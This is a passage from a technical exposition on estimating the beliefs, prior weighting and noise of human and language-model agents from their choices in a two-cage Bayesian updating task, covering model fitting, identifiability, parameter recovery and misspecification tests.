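Another agent uses the prior properly but has a leaning towards A of b0 = 0.693. On the trial in the table, the leaning exactly cancels the prior, so this agent and the prior-blind agent both have a belief of 0.584 in A and name A 70 percent of the time. On a second trial, with a prior of two thirds and three Ns, the prior-blind agent has a belief of 0.413 and names A 29 percent of the time, while the agent with the leaning has a belief of 0.737 and names A 91 percent of the time.

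Suppose an agent names A on the first trial and B on the second. The probability of that pair of choices is 0.49 for the prior-blind agent, 0.06 for the agent with the leaning, and 0.09 for a noisy Bayesian. Two choices prove little, but the ratios between these probabilities multiply as trials accumulate. Over a long record, the product of the probabilities becomes too small for a computer to store, so evaluators add the logarithms instead.

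To find the maximum likelihood estimates, a computer usually starts from one set of parameter values and moves towards values with a higher likelihood, but it can get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reduced this risk by using a grid search to choose where the optimiser started. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used a three-stage grid search, fitting the same models separately to each of 764 people and to each language-model agent. The standard errors depend on how quickly the likelihood falls away from its peak. A flat peak means the data give little information about the parameter.

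Reported probabilities contain more information than choices between two cages. If agents state how likely they think A is, the first equation becomes an ordinary regression, and the evaluator can estimate the calculation noise directly. Economists have a payment scheme that makes honesty the best policy. The participant reports a probability r, and a random device draws another number between 0 and 1. If the number is below r, the participant wins the prize when the cage is A. Otherwise, the participant wins with a probability equal to the number. For someone who believes A has probability p, the chance of winning is:

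(1 − r²)/2 + r × p

This is highest when r equals p. However, the scheme is confusing and may add noise if people don't see why reporting their true belief gives them the best expected result. An evaluator can ask a language model for a probability directly, but the model's answer may not match the beliefs that guide its choices.

### Fitting a group of agents

With a language model, the evaluator first has to decide whether one agent is the model as a whole, the model with a particular prompt, or a single run. Combining all the trials gives precise estimates but hides any differences between runs. Fitting each run separately keeps those differences, but with 20 choices per run the estimates will be very rough.

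Hierarchical fitting gives each run its own parameters but assumes that they come from a common distribution, whose mean and spread it estimates at the same time. Suppose the weights on the prior have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs. If fitting one run alone gives a weight of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.4, the combined estimate is 0.76, close to the mean because the run's data are weak. If the standard error were 0.1, it would be 0.34.

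*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) used this method on language models that chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. Each run had its own learning rate and its own value for how consistently the model picked the option it rated higher. When the options were equally good, the group averages for consistency were all between 4.998 and 5, effectively the highest value the fit allowed. The researchers interpreted this as genuinely rigid choice. That is plausible, but an estimate at the ceiling shows only that the true value is high, so comparisons between models that have all reached it mean very little.

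A hierarchical fit with one common distribution can mislead when a group contains distinct kinds of agent. If half the runs ignore the prior and half use it fully, the average weight is 0.5, which describes none of them, and the fit pulls every run's estimate towards it. A mixture model handles this case better. It assumes a small number of types, each with its own parameters, and estimates how common each type is.

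El-Gamal and Grether's version assigns each student to the rule he or she broke least often, and looks for the set of rules that leaves the fewest departures overall. Adding rules always improves the fit, so they subtracted a penalty for each one. For all 257 students, going from one rule to two raised the log likelihood by about 281 and the penalty by 185, which justified the second rule. A third rule raised the log likelihood by another 98 but the penalty by 111, so they kept only the ideal reasoner's rule and the prior-blind one.

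Assigning each student to a single rule treats doubtful cases as certain. In simulated data with random answers on 30 percent of trials, the method misclassified around 15 percent of students who used the ideal rule. It also makes students look slightly too consistent, because it always assigns each student the rule that best fits their answers.

The more common approach uses Bayes' rule to give each student a probability of belonging to each type. Suppose a student's choices match the ideal rule on 15 of 18 trials and the prior-blind rule on 13, and 30 percent of answers are random. The student's choices are then 32 times as likely under the ideal rule. If two thirds of students follow that rule, the probability that this student does is over 98 percent. For a student whose choices fit both rules equally well, the probability stays at two thirds. With two types, this approach estimated that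 31.2 percent of answers were random, compared with 30.2 percent when El-Gamal and Grether assigned each student to a single type, so the choice of method made little difference in their data.

Mu and colleagues could check a mixture against a known cause of noise, which is unusual. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same trials as the human participants and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is, from 0.01 to 1.2. They left the temperature out of the fit. For GPT-3.5, the mixture still separated a less noisy type from a noisier one, and the less noisy type had an average temperature of 0.43, about half that of the noisier type. This is good evidence that the types reflected a real difference between runs.

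### Decision efficiency

Parameters describe how an agent decides, but the evaluator also needs to know how much the agent's faults reduce its accuracy. Decision efficiency is the agent's expected rate of correct choices divided by the ideal reasoner's. It uses the probability that each answer is right, given the prior and the sample, so an agent doesn't gain or lose from luck in which cage the experimenter used.

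Mu and colleagues prefer this measure to accuracy, their name for the share of choices that match the ideal reasoner's, because some mistakes are worse than others. On the trial in the table, A is right 41.3 percent of the time and B 58.7 percent, so choosing A lowers the chance of being right by 17.5 percentage points. With a prior of two thirds and six Ns, A has a probability of 91.8 percent, and choosing B lowers the chance by 83.7 points. One mistake on this easier trial is therefore almost as bad as five on the first.

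Accuracy and efficiency can rank agents differently. Two agents might each face five close calls and five easy trials. The first makes three mistakes, all on close calls, and the second makes one, on an easy trial. The second agent has higher accuracy, 90 percent against 70, but lower efficiency, 89 percent against 93.

For similar reasons, an agent with biased beliefs can do better than a noisy Bayesian. Among the Los Angeles students, Mu and colleagues found that one type of student gave the prior too little weight but was 94.7 percent efficient. Another type had roughly Bayesian beliefs but so much noise that its efficiency was 81.6 percent.

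Efficiency depends only on how often an agent names each cage in each situation, so an evaluator can estimate it well even when several sets of beliefs would explain the choices. But the result applies only to the rewards used in the calculation. When correct answers of A and B earn the same, an overconfident agent with both weights at 2 and no noise always names the same cage as the ideal reasoner, so its efficiency is 100 percent. If a correct answer of A earns twice as much, the best policy is to name A whenever its probability is above one third. On the trial in the table, the ideal reasoner gives A a probability of 0.413 and names A, for an expected reward of 0.83. The overconfident agent gives A a probability of 0.330, just under the threshold, and names B, for an expected reward of 0.59.

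Mu and colleagues prove that only an agent with exactly Bayesian beliefs and no noise chooses optimally under every set of rewards. They argue that this makes beliefs especially important for language models, because the stakes of an answer vary widely between users and the evaluator seldom knows them.

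## Choosing trials and checking that the data determine the parameters

An evaluator usually has to infer a system's beliefs from its choices, but very different beliefs can lead to the same choices, which leaves some parameters unidentified. A parameter is weakly identified if different values would produce such similar behaviour that the data barely constrain it. Both problems occur in the two-cage model. More trials of the same kind never help with an unidentified parameter, and a weakly identified one may need thousands, so the evaluator should check for both problems before running the experiment.

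### Beliefs that choices cannot reveal

Suppose that naming the right cage earns a reward R. The chance of naming A becomes:

1 / (1 + exp(R × (1 − 2p) / σ))

Mu and colleagues point out that R and σ matter only through their ratio. An agent with a σ of 2 that plays for $10 makes the same choices as an agent with a σ of 0.2 that plays for $1. The usual solution is to set R to 1, so that σ measures noise relative to the reward. Comparisons between groups then need care. El-Gamal and Grether offered some of their Los Angeles students $10 for a right answer on one randomly chosen trial, and their Wisconsin students $20 for each right answer on three. If one group had a lower σ, its members might have been less erratic or just cared more about the prize. A language model is usually offered no prize, so its σ is even harder to compare with a person's.

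The ratio is easy to estimate once the evaluator knows what each option is worth to the agent. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies a similar choice rule to language models, proves that one pair of options with different values is enough. The log odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference in value times the agent's sensitivity, which corresponds to 1/σ. But in the cage task, the value of each option depends on the agent's beliefs, which the evaluator doesn't know.

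The second exact failure occurs when agents make no random errors. With equal rewards, any such agent with no leaning makes the same choices as the ideal reasoner if its two weights equal the same positive number, k. The overconfident agent, with both weights at 2, is one example. With k at 0.01, an agent gives A a probability of only 50.6 percent after six Ns and a prior of two thirds. With k at 100, it is almost certain even in the closest cases. Perfect choices therefore don't show that an agent has Bayesian beliefs, and the better a system gets at a task, the less can be learned from its choices about how confident it is. Unequal rewards can expose the difference, as they did for the overconfident agent, provided the agent values the answers as the evaluator intends.

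*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives a general definition of this kind of ambiguity. Two models of a person's priorities are "scale-free indistinguishable" if they predict the same choices when the noise is allowed to vary. The paper studies the limit in which every question is repeated infinitely many times, so there is no sampling error and any remaining ambiguity comes from the questions and the model.

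### Very different beliefs, nearly the same choices

The pattern of an agent's errors carries some information about its beliefs, since errors should become rarer as the agent grows more certain. But this information can be very limited, as the following example shows. One agent has weights of 0.8 and a σ of 0.2. Another has weights of 0.008 and a σ of 0.002, both 100 times smaller. Neither has a leaning towards a cage.

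| Prior for A and sample | Belief in A, first agent | Belief in A, second agent | Names A, first agent | Names A, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third, four Ns | 0.430 | 0.499 | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| One half, five Ns | 0.696 | 0.502 | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Two thirds, six Ns | 0.874 | 0.505 | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| 99 in 100, four Ns | 0.981 | 0.510 | 99.2% | 99.995% |

The first agent holds moderately confident beliefs, and the second stays close to even odds whatever it sees. Yet in all 21 situations of the original experiment, their chances of naming A differ by less than two percentage points. When beliefs are near one half, 1 − 2p is almost proportional to the log odds, so dividing the weights and the noise by the same number barely changes the chance of naming A. If the first agent produced the data, it would typically take about 2,000 trials to make that agent's parameter values 20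 times as likely as the second agent's, and more if the fit could also adjust the second agent's noise.

Mu and colleagues prove that the choice probabilities determine all four parameters if the trials include priors arbitrarily close to zero and one. As the prior for A approaches one, the belief of any agent that gives the prior positive weight also approaches one. The agent's chance of naming A then approaches 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ)), which depends only on σ. For the first agent, this limit is 99.3 percent. Once the evaluator knows σ, they can calculate the agent's belief in every other situation from its choice probability, and then calculate the weights from those beliefs. The argument fails for a prior-blind agent, because its belief does not depend on the prior. For that agent, the evaluator would need overwhelming samples instead.

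In 500 trials like those in the last row of the table, the first agent would name B about four times, and the second would almost certainly never do so. But the estimate then depends on a few rare errors. A model that misread one prompt in a hundred but otherwise chose perfectly would make about as many errors on these trials as an agent with a σ of 0.2.

Another option is to measure something besides choices. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) proves that brain recordings can separate two models that predict the same choices if and only if the models imply different distributions for the quantities the brain encodes, given those choices. Stated probabilities could also separate the models here. With a prior of two thirds, the first agent would report 87 percent after six Ns and the second 50.5 percent, as long as each reported the belief that guided its choices.

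### When a prior looks like a loss function

Models of perception have a similar confound between an agent's prior and its loss function, which sets how bad each kind of error is. In the cage task, an agent that names A only when the sample favours A by more than 2 to 1 may have a prior that makes B twice as likely as A. An agent that starts with equal priors but treats errors as twice as bad when the answer is B would always make the same choices.

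The confound also affects estimates on a continuous scale. Suppose an observer judges the lengths of lines from blurred images. The standard deviation is 5 cm for its sensory noise and 10 cm for its prior, so the best estimate puts 80 percent of the weight on the sensed length and 20 percent on the prior mean. If its estimates are consistently 2 cm shorter than an ideal observer's, its prior mean may be 10 cm too low. Alternatively, its prior may be correct, but it treats overestimates as twice as bad as underestimates of the same size. Both explanations predict a shift of about 2 cm on every trial.

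More blur can distinguish the two explanations. If the sensory noise rises to 10 cm, the first predicts a shift of 5 cm, because the observer relies more on its mistaken prior, while the second predicts a shift of about 3 cm.

The spread of the prior can also be hard to separate from the sensory noise. With the noise at 10 cm and the prior's standard deviation at 20 cm, the best weights are again 80 and 20 percent. This observer's estimates should vary more from trial to trial than the first observer's, but extra randomness in the first observer's responses could produce the same variation. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) found this problem in simulated data, where the absolute sizes of the two parameters had little influence on behaviour and their fitted values were strongly correlated. An evaluator who knows one parameter, for example from a separate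 test of how well the observer sees, can hold it at that value and estimate the other.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, warned that researchers trusted Bayesian models to recover priors and loss functions even though several combinations of the two could give indistinguishable results. They proposed a way to check a planned experiment for this problem and improve the experiment. More recent theoretical results are more favourable. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, a 2025 preprint, proves that behaviour can in principle determine the components of a Bayesian model under broad conditions, even if the researcher knows neither the prior nor how the observer encodes the stimulus. *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, a conference abstract, covers both continuous estimates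 and choices between two options, and reports that researchers can identify the prior and the encoding if they know the loss function.

These guarantees don't cover every design. If the evaluator tests only one level of blur, no number of trials will distinguish the two explanations for the short estimates. Many researchers also assume the loss function instead of estimating it. For example, *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) infers people's prior and encoding by assuming that they minimise squared error when they judge probabilities. An evaluator can tell a language model how its answers will be scored, but has to assume that the model adopts that scoring. For the same reason, it is hard to distinguish unusual goals from irrationality.

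### Checking a design before collecting data

The evaluator first checks whether the trials vary each factor independently. They don't if every trial has even prior odds or, less obviously, if two factors vary together. Suppose the prior and the sample always favour the same cage to the same degree. Then only the sum of b1 and b2 affects the choices, so an ideal reasoner with weights of 1 and 1 behaves exactly like an agent with weights of 2 and 0. The evaluator needs trials in which the prior and the sample favour different cages, and should swap the labels A and B on some trials to separate a habit of answering "A" from a belief about a particular cage.

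Records of ordinary use rarely have this structure, because nobody arranged for the factors to vary separately. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) describes a model of students' knowledge whose parameters could be recovered exactly from carefully designed inputs but not from observational data. The model predicted students' answers less accurately than a standard neural network on all three datasets tested. The researchers accepted the lower accuracy because they could prove under which conditions the data determine the parameters and then test whether a dataset meets those conditions.

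Next, the evaluator simulates the experiment by generating choices from agents with known parameter values on the planned trials, using as many trials as the evaluator can run in the real experiment. The evaluator then fits the model to these choices and compares the estimates with the true values, a check called parameter recovery. The simulated agents should cover the range of plausible values, since a design may work well for a noisy agent and fail for one that is almost perfect.

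For the two-cage model, a standard approximation shows roughly what recovery would find. Suppose the true values are 0.8 for both weights and 0.2 for σ, the evaluator runs 1,000 trials of the Los Angeles design, and the fit correctly fixes b0 at zero. The standard error of b1 is about 0.44, more than half the true value, but the standard error of the difference between b1 and b2 is only 0.07. The design can therefore show whether an agent neglects the prior, but it provides very little information about how confident the agent is. Recovery in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* also showed that choices between uncertain options carried little information about parameters other than the sensitivity.

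When a recovery test shows that a parameter is hard to estimate, the evaluator can see why by plotting the likelihood over a grid of values for two parameters. A sharp peak means that the data constrain both parameters, while a long ridge means that the two can change together with almost no loss of fit. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, responds to questions from people whose models had such a ridge and nothing else to constrain the parameters. In the two-cage model, a ridge runs from the first agent's values almost to zero, along the line where the weights are four times σ.

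A good fit does not rule out a ridge, because every point along a ridge fits well. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a system that writes models of human behaviour and checks them for this problem. The system looks for parameters whose estimates are strongly correlated or barely differ between people, and has a language model remove or merge them. It keeps the simpler version if that performs about as well. The remaining estimates are more stable, but their accuracy depends on the simplification. In the two-cage model, for example, fixing σ at 0.2 would give precise weights, but they would be wrong if σ were really 0.002.

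The last step is to report intervals as well as estimates. Bayesian intervals need particular care. As *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) explains, a fully specified Bayesian model gives a posterior distribution for any quantity, whether or not the data identify it. Suppose the trials show only that b1 and b2 add up to 2, and the evaluator's prior gives each weight a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With unlimited data, the 95 percent interval for b1 runs from about 0.3 to 1.7. The width of this interval comes entirely from the evaluator's assumptions about the two weights, even though it is narrower than the prior and looks like a measurement of b1. Plotting the prior beside the posterior helps readers see how much the data contributed, and repeating the fit with a wider prior shows whether the interval widens too.

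If these checks fail, the better response is usually to change the trials or to report only the combinations of parameters that the data do determine, such as the ratio of the two weights. A more sophisticated fitting method will rarely help much.

### Choices, stated probabilities and token probabilities

The evaluator can collect three kinds of data from a language model: the cage it names, the probability it states for each cage when asked, and the token probabilities it assigned to the possible answers just before it gave one. Some developers provide these token probabilities with the text.

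Sun and Zhang (2026) show in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* how to use token probabilities when a model writes a few words before it answers. They find the first token that settles the choice, take the probabilities of the tokens for each option at that point, and rescale them to add up to one, calling the result "model belief". Its average over many runs equals the share of runs in which the model chooses each option, as long as the evaluator samples at a temperature of 1 from the full vocabulary. It also varies less than the choices do, because it leaves out the randomness of sampling the token that settles the choice.

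Using token probabilities instead of recorded choices can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to choose between two brands of nappy, or neither, at 16 different prices, with 1,000 runs at each price, and estimated how sensitive its choices were to price. To have a 95 percent chance of coming within 10 percent of the full-data estimate, they needed 93 runs per price with recorded choices but only 5 with token probabilities. To come within 5 percent, they needed 383 runs per price with recorded choices and 16 with token probabilities. With GPT-5.2, a newer model, token probabilities reduced the number of runs by a factor of about six.

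The same experiment shows that precision and identification are separate problems. GPT-4o hardly ever chose to buy neither brand, so the data could determine the difference in attractiveness between the two brands but barely constrained how attractive each was compared with buying nothing. With 1,000 runs at each of the 13 prices used for fitting, the estimate for one brand was 32 with a standard error of 47. Using token probabilities reduced the standard error only to 46.

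In the two-cage model, token probabilities give the chance that the AI system names A, not its belief about the cages. They could distinguish a 97.7 percent chance from a 99.2 percent one with far fewer runs, which would help to separate the two agents in the table. But the conclusion would then depend on the logit rule being accurate to within about a percentage point, and the rule may be too simple for that. Token probabilities also help less if the system reasons at length before answering. Its reasoning may already have determined which cage it will name, in which case the token probability will be close to zero or one and add little information beyond the choice itself.

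Stated probabilities are the most direct evidence of belief, but when Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o for its probability of choosing each brand, its answers differed markedly from how often it actually chose each one. An evaluator who collects both can fit the weights to each separately and report any disagreement. Assuming that the stated probabilities are the beliefs behind the choices would hide any such disagreement.

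### Settings, wording and memory

The sampling temperature affects the noise parameter, σ. If a model answers without reasoning first, sampling at temperature T divides its log odds of naming A by T, which has the same effect on its choices as multiplying σ by T. A model with a σ of 0.2 at a temperature of 1 would appear to have a σ of 0.1 at a temperature of 0.5. At temperatures near zero, the choices are almost free of noise, so once again every positive k produces the same choices, and repeating a prompt adds little information.

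If the model writes other text before its answer, the temperature also changes that text, and this simple relation no longer holds. Sun and Zhang found that, for this reason, even token probabilities can give biased averages at temperatures other than 1. The safest choice is the temperature at which people will use the system, or 1 if the aim is to measure the model's own distribution.

Reasoning effort needs similar treatment. Mu and colleagues prompted models both with and without a request for reasoning. An evaluator should fit each setting as a separate agent before deciding whether to combine them, because working through the arithmetic may change a model's weights as well as its noise.

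If the parameters describe how the model handles evidence, rewording the task should not change them. Mu and colleagues replaced the cages with ponds and kept the mathematics the same. The cage problem is a textbook exercise published long before any of the tested models existed, so a model may have learned its solution without learning to weigh evidence in general. If the weights are close to one for the familiar version but not for an equivalent problem with new numbers in a new setting, the model probably remembered the solution to the familiar one.

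### Answers that cannot be fitted

When a reply contained no usable answer, Mu and colleagues sent the prompt again, which is reasonable if the failures are unrelated to the problem. If a model fails more often when the options are nearly equal, the remaining answers will make it look more decisive than it is, so the evaluator should report the failures for each kind of trial. Other replies have the right form but make no sense. One gave a probability of 2, which could have been a mistake or meant 2 percent.

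Probabilities of exactly zero or one are a more serious problem, because their log odds are infinite. Vitali and Banaji (2026) encountered this problem in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, when they repeated a 2019 study of people with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each of 840 sessions, they told a model that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after it was told that one of them had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery, before or after the other questions. These answers supply the prior, the posterior and the likelihood ratio, so in principle the evaluator could fit both weights.

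In 99 to 100 percent of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the posterior has to be 100 percent whatever the prior. Some conditions had no variation. Vitali and Banaji based their main analysis on tests that use only the rank order of the answers, and found the models close to optimal. This result is weak evidence that the models combine priors and evidence well, because a model that ignored the prior would also answer 100 percent.

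An evaluator could replace the zero with a small number to make the data usable, but the result would depend on the number chosen. If a model estimates that 30 percent of doctors perform surgery, replacing the zero with 1 percent gives a likelihood ratio of 30, and replacing it with 0.1 percent gives 300. To explain the same change in belief, the weight on the evidence would have to be about 1.7 times as large with 1 percent as with 0.1 percent.

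The order of the questions also mattered. When Claude estimated the percentages first, all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 100 percent, which follows from what it had just written, that no nurses perform surgery. When it estimated the percentages last, the median posterior was 95 percent. The order had a smaller effect on people.

A better design would avoid evidence that a model treats as conclusive. The evaluator could state the percentages in the prompt, as the cage experiment does with the contents of the cages, or choose an activity that both doctors and nurses perform, such as CPR, which the original study also asked people about. The models would probably have given finite ratios for CPR.

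## Testing whether the shared model is wrong

Parameter recovery tests a fitting procedure on simulated agents that follow the model by construction, so it can show that the procedure works when the model is right, but not whether the model is right. A misspecified model, one whose form doesn't match the process that produced the data, can pass every check in the previous section.

### One set of choices, two conclusions

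Mu and colleagues fitted two models to the same choices by 221 of the California students, assuming that all the students followed one rule. The structural logit gave a weight of 2.38 to the sample and 1.86 to the prior, with standard errors of 0.28 and 0.19. By these estimates, the typical student neglects the prior, as the representativeness heuristic predicts. The structural probit, which El-Gamal and Grether introduced in 1999, gave weights of 1.05 and 0.97, with standard errors of 0.04. A test did not reject the Bayesian values of one for both weights and zero for the bias (P = 0.13).

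The two models put the noise in different places. In the logit, the agent calculates its belief exactly and then chooses somewhat erratically. In the probit, the agent makes random errors when it calculates the log odds and then always names the cage it thinks more likely:

probability of naming A = Φ(b0 + b1 × log likelihood ratio + b2 × log prior odds)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula sets the standard deviation of the calculation errors to one, because doubling both the weights and the errors would leave the agent's choices unchanged. The two models' weights are therefore comparable in ratio but not in size. The weight on the sample is 1.28 times the weight on the prior in the logit, and 1.08 times in the probit.

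The table shows how well six models fit the students' choices. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower values are better.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rule | 4 | −1,952 | 3,912 |
| Structural probit | 3 | −1,847 | 3,700 |
| Simple logit on the prior and the number of Ns | 3 | −1,821 | 3,648 |
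| Noisy Bayesian | 1 | −1,801 | 3,604 |
| Structural logit | 4 | −1,773 | 3,554 |
| Small neural network | 5 | −1,772 | 3,554 |

The structural logit fits better than the probit by 74 log-likelihood points, far more than one extra parameter would usually add by chance. Mu and colleagues attribute the difference to easy cases, where students made mistakes to which the probit assigns almost no probability. With a prior of one third and no Ns, the fitted probit predicts an answer of A about once in 1,400 trials, compared with about once in 15 for the fitted logit. Each such answer lowers the probit's log-likelihood by 7.3 and the logit's by 2.7, so a few dozen careless answers can determine which model fits better.

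The probit sometimes fits better than the logit. With a prior of two thirds and five Ns, the students made 12 errors in 268 answers, while the probit predicts 10 and the logit predicts 20. A probit with a small rate of random answers would also allow for mistakes in easy cases, but Mu and colleagues did not include one among their six models. The logit is still better supported than the probit, and a test using the logit firmly rejects Bayesian weights. But part of the logit's advantage comes from mistakes that may have little to do with how students weigh evidence, so the size of the bias remains uncertain.

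### Comparing models and simulating from them

Comparing models shows which one fits best, but they may all be wrong. Including a very flexible model indicates how much the fit could still improve. The neural network in the table has an extra parameter, but its log-likelihood is only one point higher than the structural logit's, and Mu and colleagues found that larger networks did not predict the students' choices substantially better. For the group as a whole, the structural logit therefore captures nearly everything that can be predicted from the prior and the sample.

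A model can fit the group well and still describe the individuals badly. To check for this, the evaluator simulates choices from the fitted model and tests whether they reproduce patterns that the fit did not target directly. For example, individual students matched the ideal reasoner on 80.9 percent of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points. Each student made only a small number of decisions, but if they had all followed one rule, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 9 points, so they must have differed in how they chose.

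Allowing three types of student raised the log-likelihood from −1,773 to −1,655. About half the students gave the sample roughly twice as much weight as the prior. The others were noisy Bayesians, with a σ of 0.16 for 29 percent of all students and 0.75 for another 21 percent. When Mu and colleagues instead assigned each student to a single type, the largest group seemed to have almost flat beliefs and almost no noise, which is another case of the weak identification described earlier. Under both methods, about half the students relied more on the sample than on the prior, and overall decision efficiency was 93 percent. Because these conclusions don't depend on the method, they are safer to report than the beliefs of any one type.

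Simulation can also fail to expose a wrong model, because the model may reproduce every pattern the evaluator thinks to check. In perception research, *Point Estimate Observers* (Schütt, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) compared the Bayesian observer with a simpler alternative. To choose between two categories, a Bayesian observer adds up the probabilities of all the possible states in each category, while a point-estimate observer considers only the most probable state in each. Suppose a ball came from one of three cages in room A or from the only cage in room B. After seeing the ball, both observers give each cage in room A a probability of 20 percent and the cage in room B 40 percent. The Bayesian observer names room A, which has 60 percent in total, and the point-estimate observer names room B.

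Schütt and colleagues fitted both models to people's choices in five earlier experiments, with the same allowances for noise, bias and lapses of attention. The point-estimate observer did better in two:

- When people judged whether a tilted shape came from a narrow or a wide range of angles, it led by 25 log-likelihood points per person on average, though the result varied greatly between people.
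- When people judged whether two line segments belonged to the same straight line, a version with an optimally adjusted criterion led by about 6 points.

The models fitted about equally well in a visual search task and a memory task. In the fifth experiment, people saw four striped patches and reported which way the odd one out was tilted. The Bayesian observer fitted every participant better, by an average of 174 points. Schütt and colleagues suggest that people may have used fuller calculations in this task because considering only one possibility would have hurt their performance especially badly.

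All five original experiments included model recovery checks, in which researchers showed they could tell similar models apart in simulated data. Those checks assume that one of the candidate models produced the choices. With real people, two models can fit equally well because they predict the same choices, as seems to have happened in the search and memory tasks. The evaluator then needs different trials. Two models can also fit equally well because both are wrong in different ways. In the task with narrow and wide ranges, the point-estimate observer fitted about as well as an observer that relies on random samples, but the two predicted different choices. The evaluator then needs a better model, because more trials of the same kind won't fix the problem.

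### From six balls to seven

Predicting held-out trials guards against overfitting, in which a flexible model fits noise in the data. But trials held out at random come from the same design as the rest, so predicting them is a weak test of whether the parameters will stay fixed when conditions change. To test that, the evaluator needs to predict choices under a new design and then refit the model to the data from that design.

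The Wisconsin experiment allowed both tests. Its 79 students completed the six-ball task and the seven-ball task on successive days, about half of them in each order. Mu and colleagues first fitted the structural logit to the six-ball trials, with three types:

| Share of students | Weight on sample | Weight on prior | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.48 | 1.40 | 0.07 |
| 24% | 1.25 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
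| 44% | 2.48 | 1.39 | 0.32 |

They then used these parameters to predict the seven-ball choices, where a high number of Ns favours cage B instead of cage A. The predictions were fairly accurate, including the reversal. This is good evidence that the logit should use the likelihood ratio, since a rule based only on the number of Ns would have predicted the opposite.

Refitting the model to the seven-ball trials gave a less favourable result. The share of students using efficient rules rose from 32 to 77 percent, while the other 23 percent answered much more noisily. A test rejected the hypothesis that the students had used the same rules in both tasks (P = 0.002). Mu and colleagues suspect that the new design prompted some students to think harder. With seven balls and cages containing 40 and 60 percent Ns, no sample exactly matches either cage's proportions, so the representativeness heuristic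 is harder to apply. El-Gamal and Grether also concluded, using a probit, that the students changed their rules, so this finding does not depend on choosing the logit.

The predictions can be good even though the parameters changed, because quite different parameters can produce similar choice rates, and a statistical test can detect differences too small to matter for a forecast. An evaluator could use the six-ball estimates to predict choices in a similar task, but not to describe how much weight a student gives to prior odds in general.

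An experiment by Charles Holt and Angela Smith gave a similar result. In it, 22 people at the University of Virginia stated how likely they thought a sample was to have come from one of two cups. Mu and colleagues fitted the model to trials with one or two draws, and it predicted the median answers well for three or four draws. But when they refitted it to those longer samples, the estimated share of noisy Bayesians rose from 27 to 55 percent, and the standard deviation of the calculation errors fell from 1.22 to 0.74. The participants stated their beliefs directly, so the difficulty of inferring beliefs from choices can't explain the change. The setting seemed to matter too. Over all the trials, the fit classed 45 percent of the Virginia participants as noisy Bayesians, but none of those in an online version of the experiment, where 62 percent gave too much weight to the prior.

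### The same people in different tasks

Learning parameters can change even more between tasks. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. A learning rate measures how far each outcome moves a person's estimate of an option's value. At 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. The average learning rate after good outcomes was:

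- 0.07 when feedback was always reliable but people had to learn the right response to several pictures at once;
- 0.22 when a correct choice earned a reward only 70 percent of the time;
- 0.77 when the winning box switched sides without warning.

The estimates varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task. Average forgetting was more than three times as high in the task with several pictures as in the task with 70 percent rewards, and a person's forgetting in one did not predict their forgetting in the other. But people whose decisions were noisier in the task with 70 percent rewards also tended to make noisier decisions in each of the other two tasks.

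Noisy estimates could have hidden stable parameters, so Eckstein and colleagues simulated agents that kept the same parameters in all three tasks, then fitted the simulated data the same way as the human data. In most comparisons, the simulated agents' parameters matched across tasks much more closely than people's did, so the fitting procedure could have detected stable parameters in people if they existed.

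The changes make sense given what each task demanded, since an ideal reasoner would also learn quickly when the winning box keeps switching. A learning rate is therefore more like El-Gamal and Grether's cutoffs than a structural parameter, because it describes behaviour under one set of conditions. How often the agent expects the environment to change would be a better candidate for a structural parameter. The models also differed between tasks. The model for the picture task had a separate component for working memory, so its learning rate of 0.07 describes only the slower learning that working memory did not account for. An evaluator who compares an AI system's learning rate with a published human figure should use the same task and the same model. A model that leaves out a habit of repeating earlier choices, for instance, can make learning look biased when it isn't.

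### When a model built for people meets an AI system

The structural logit suits people partly because they make most of their mistakes when the evidence is nearly balanced, and they name A more often as the evidence for A grows. A language model can make mistakes that follow neither pattern.

Mu and colleagues found this when they gave the Wisconsin trials to a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. Students' errors were spread across nearly all combinations of prior and sample, but GPT-3.5 was consistently right on some and often wrong on others. With three Ns and a prior of 0.6, the cages are almost equally likely. The students divided their answers between them, while GPT-3.5 almost always named B. Five Ns with the same prior make a much clearer case for A, but GPT-3.5 named A far less often than the fitted model predicted. Stronger evidence for A could make it less likely to name A, so its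 choices were not monotone in the evidence.

The structural logit can't produce such choices because, whatever its weights, the chance of naming A can only move in one direction as the number of Ns increases. A version with two types still fitted most of GPT-3.5's six-ball choices well, but it predicted the seven-ball choices poorly. An evaluator who had checked only the overall fit on the six-ball trials could easily have trusted the estimated weights.

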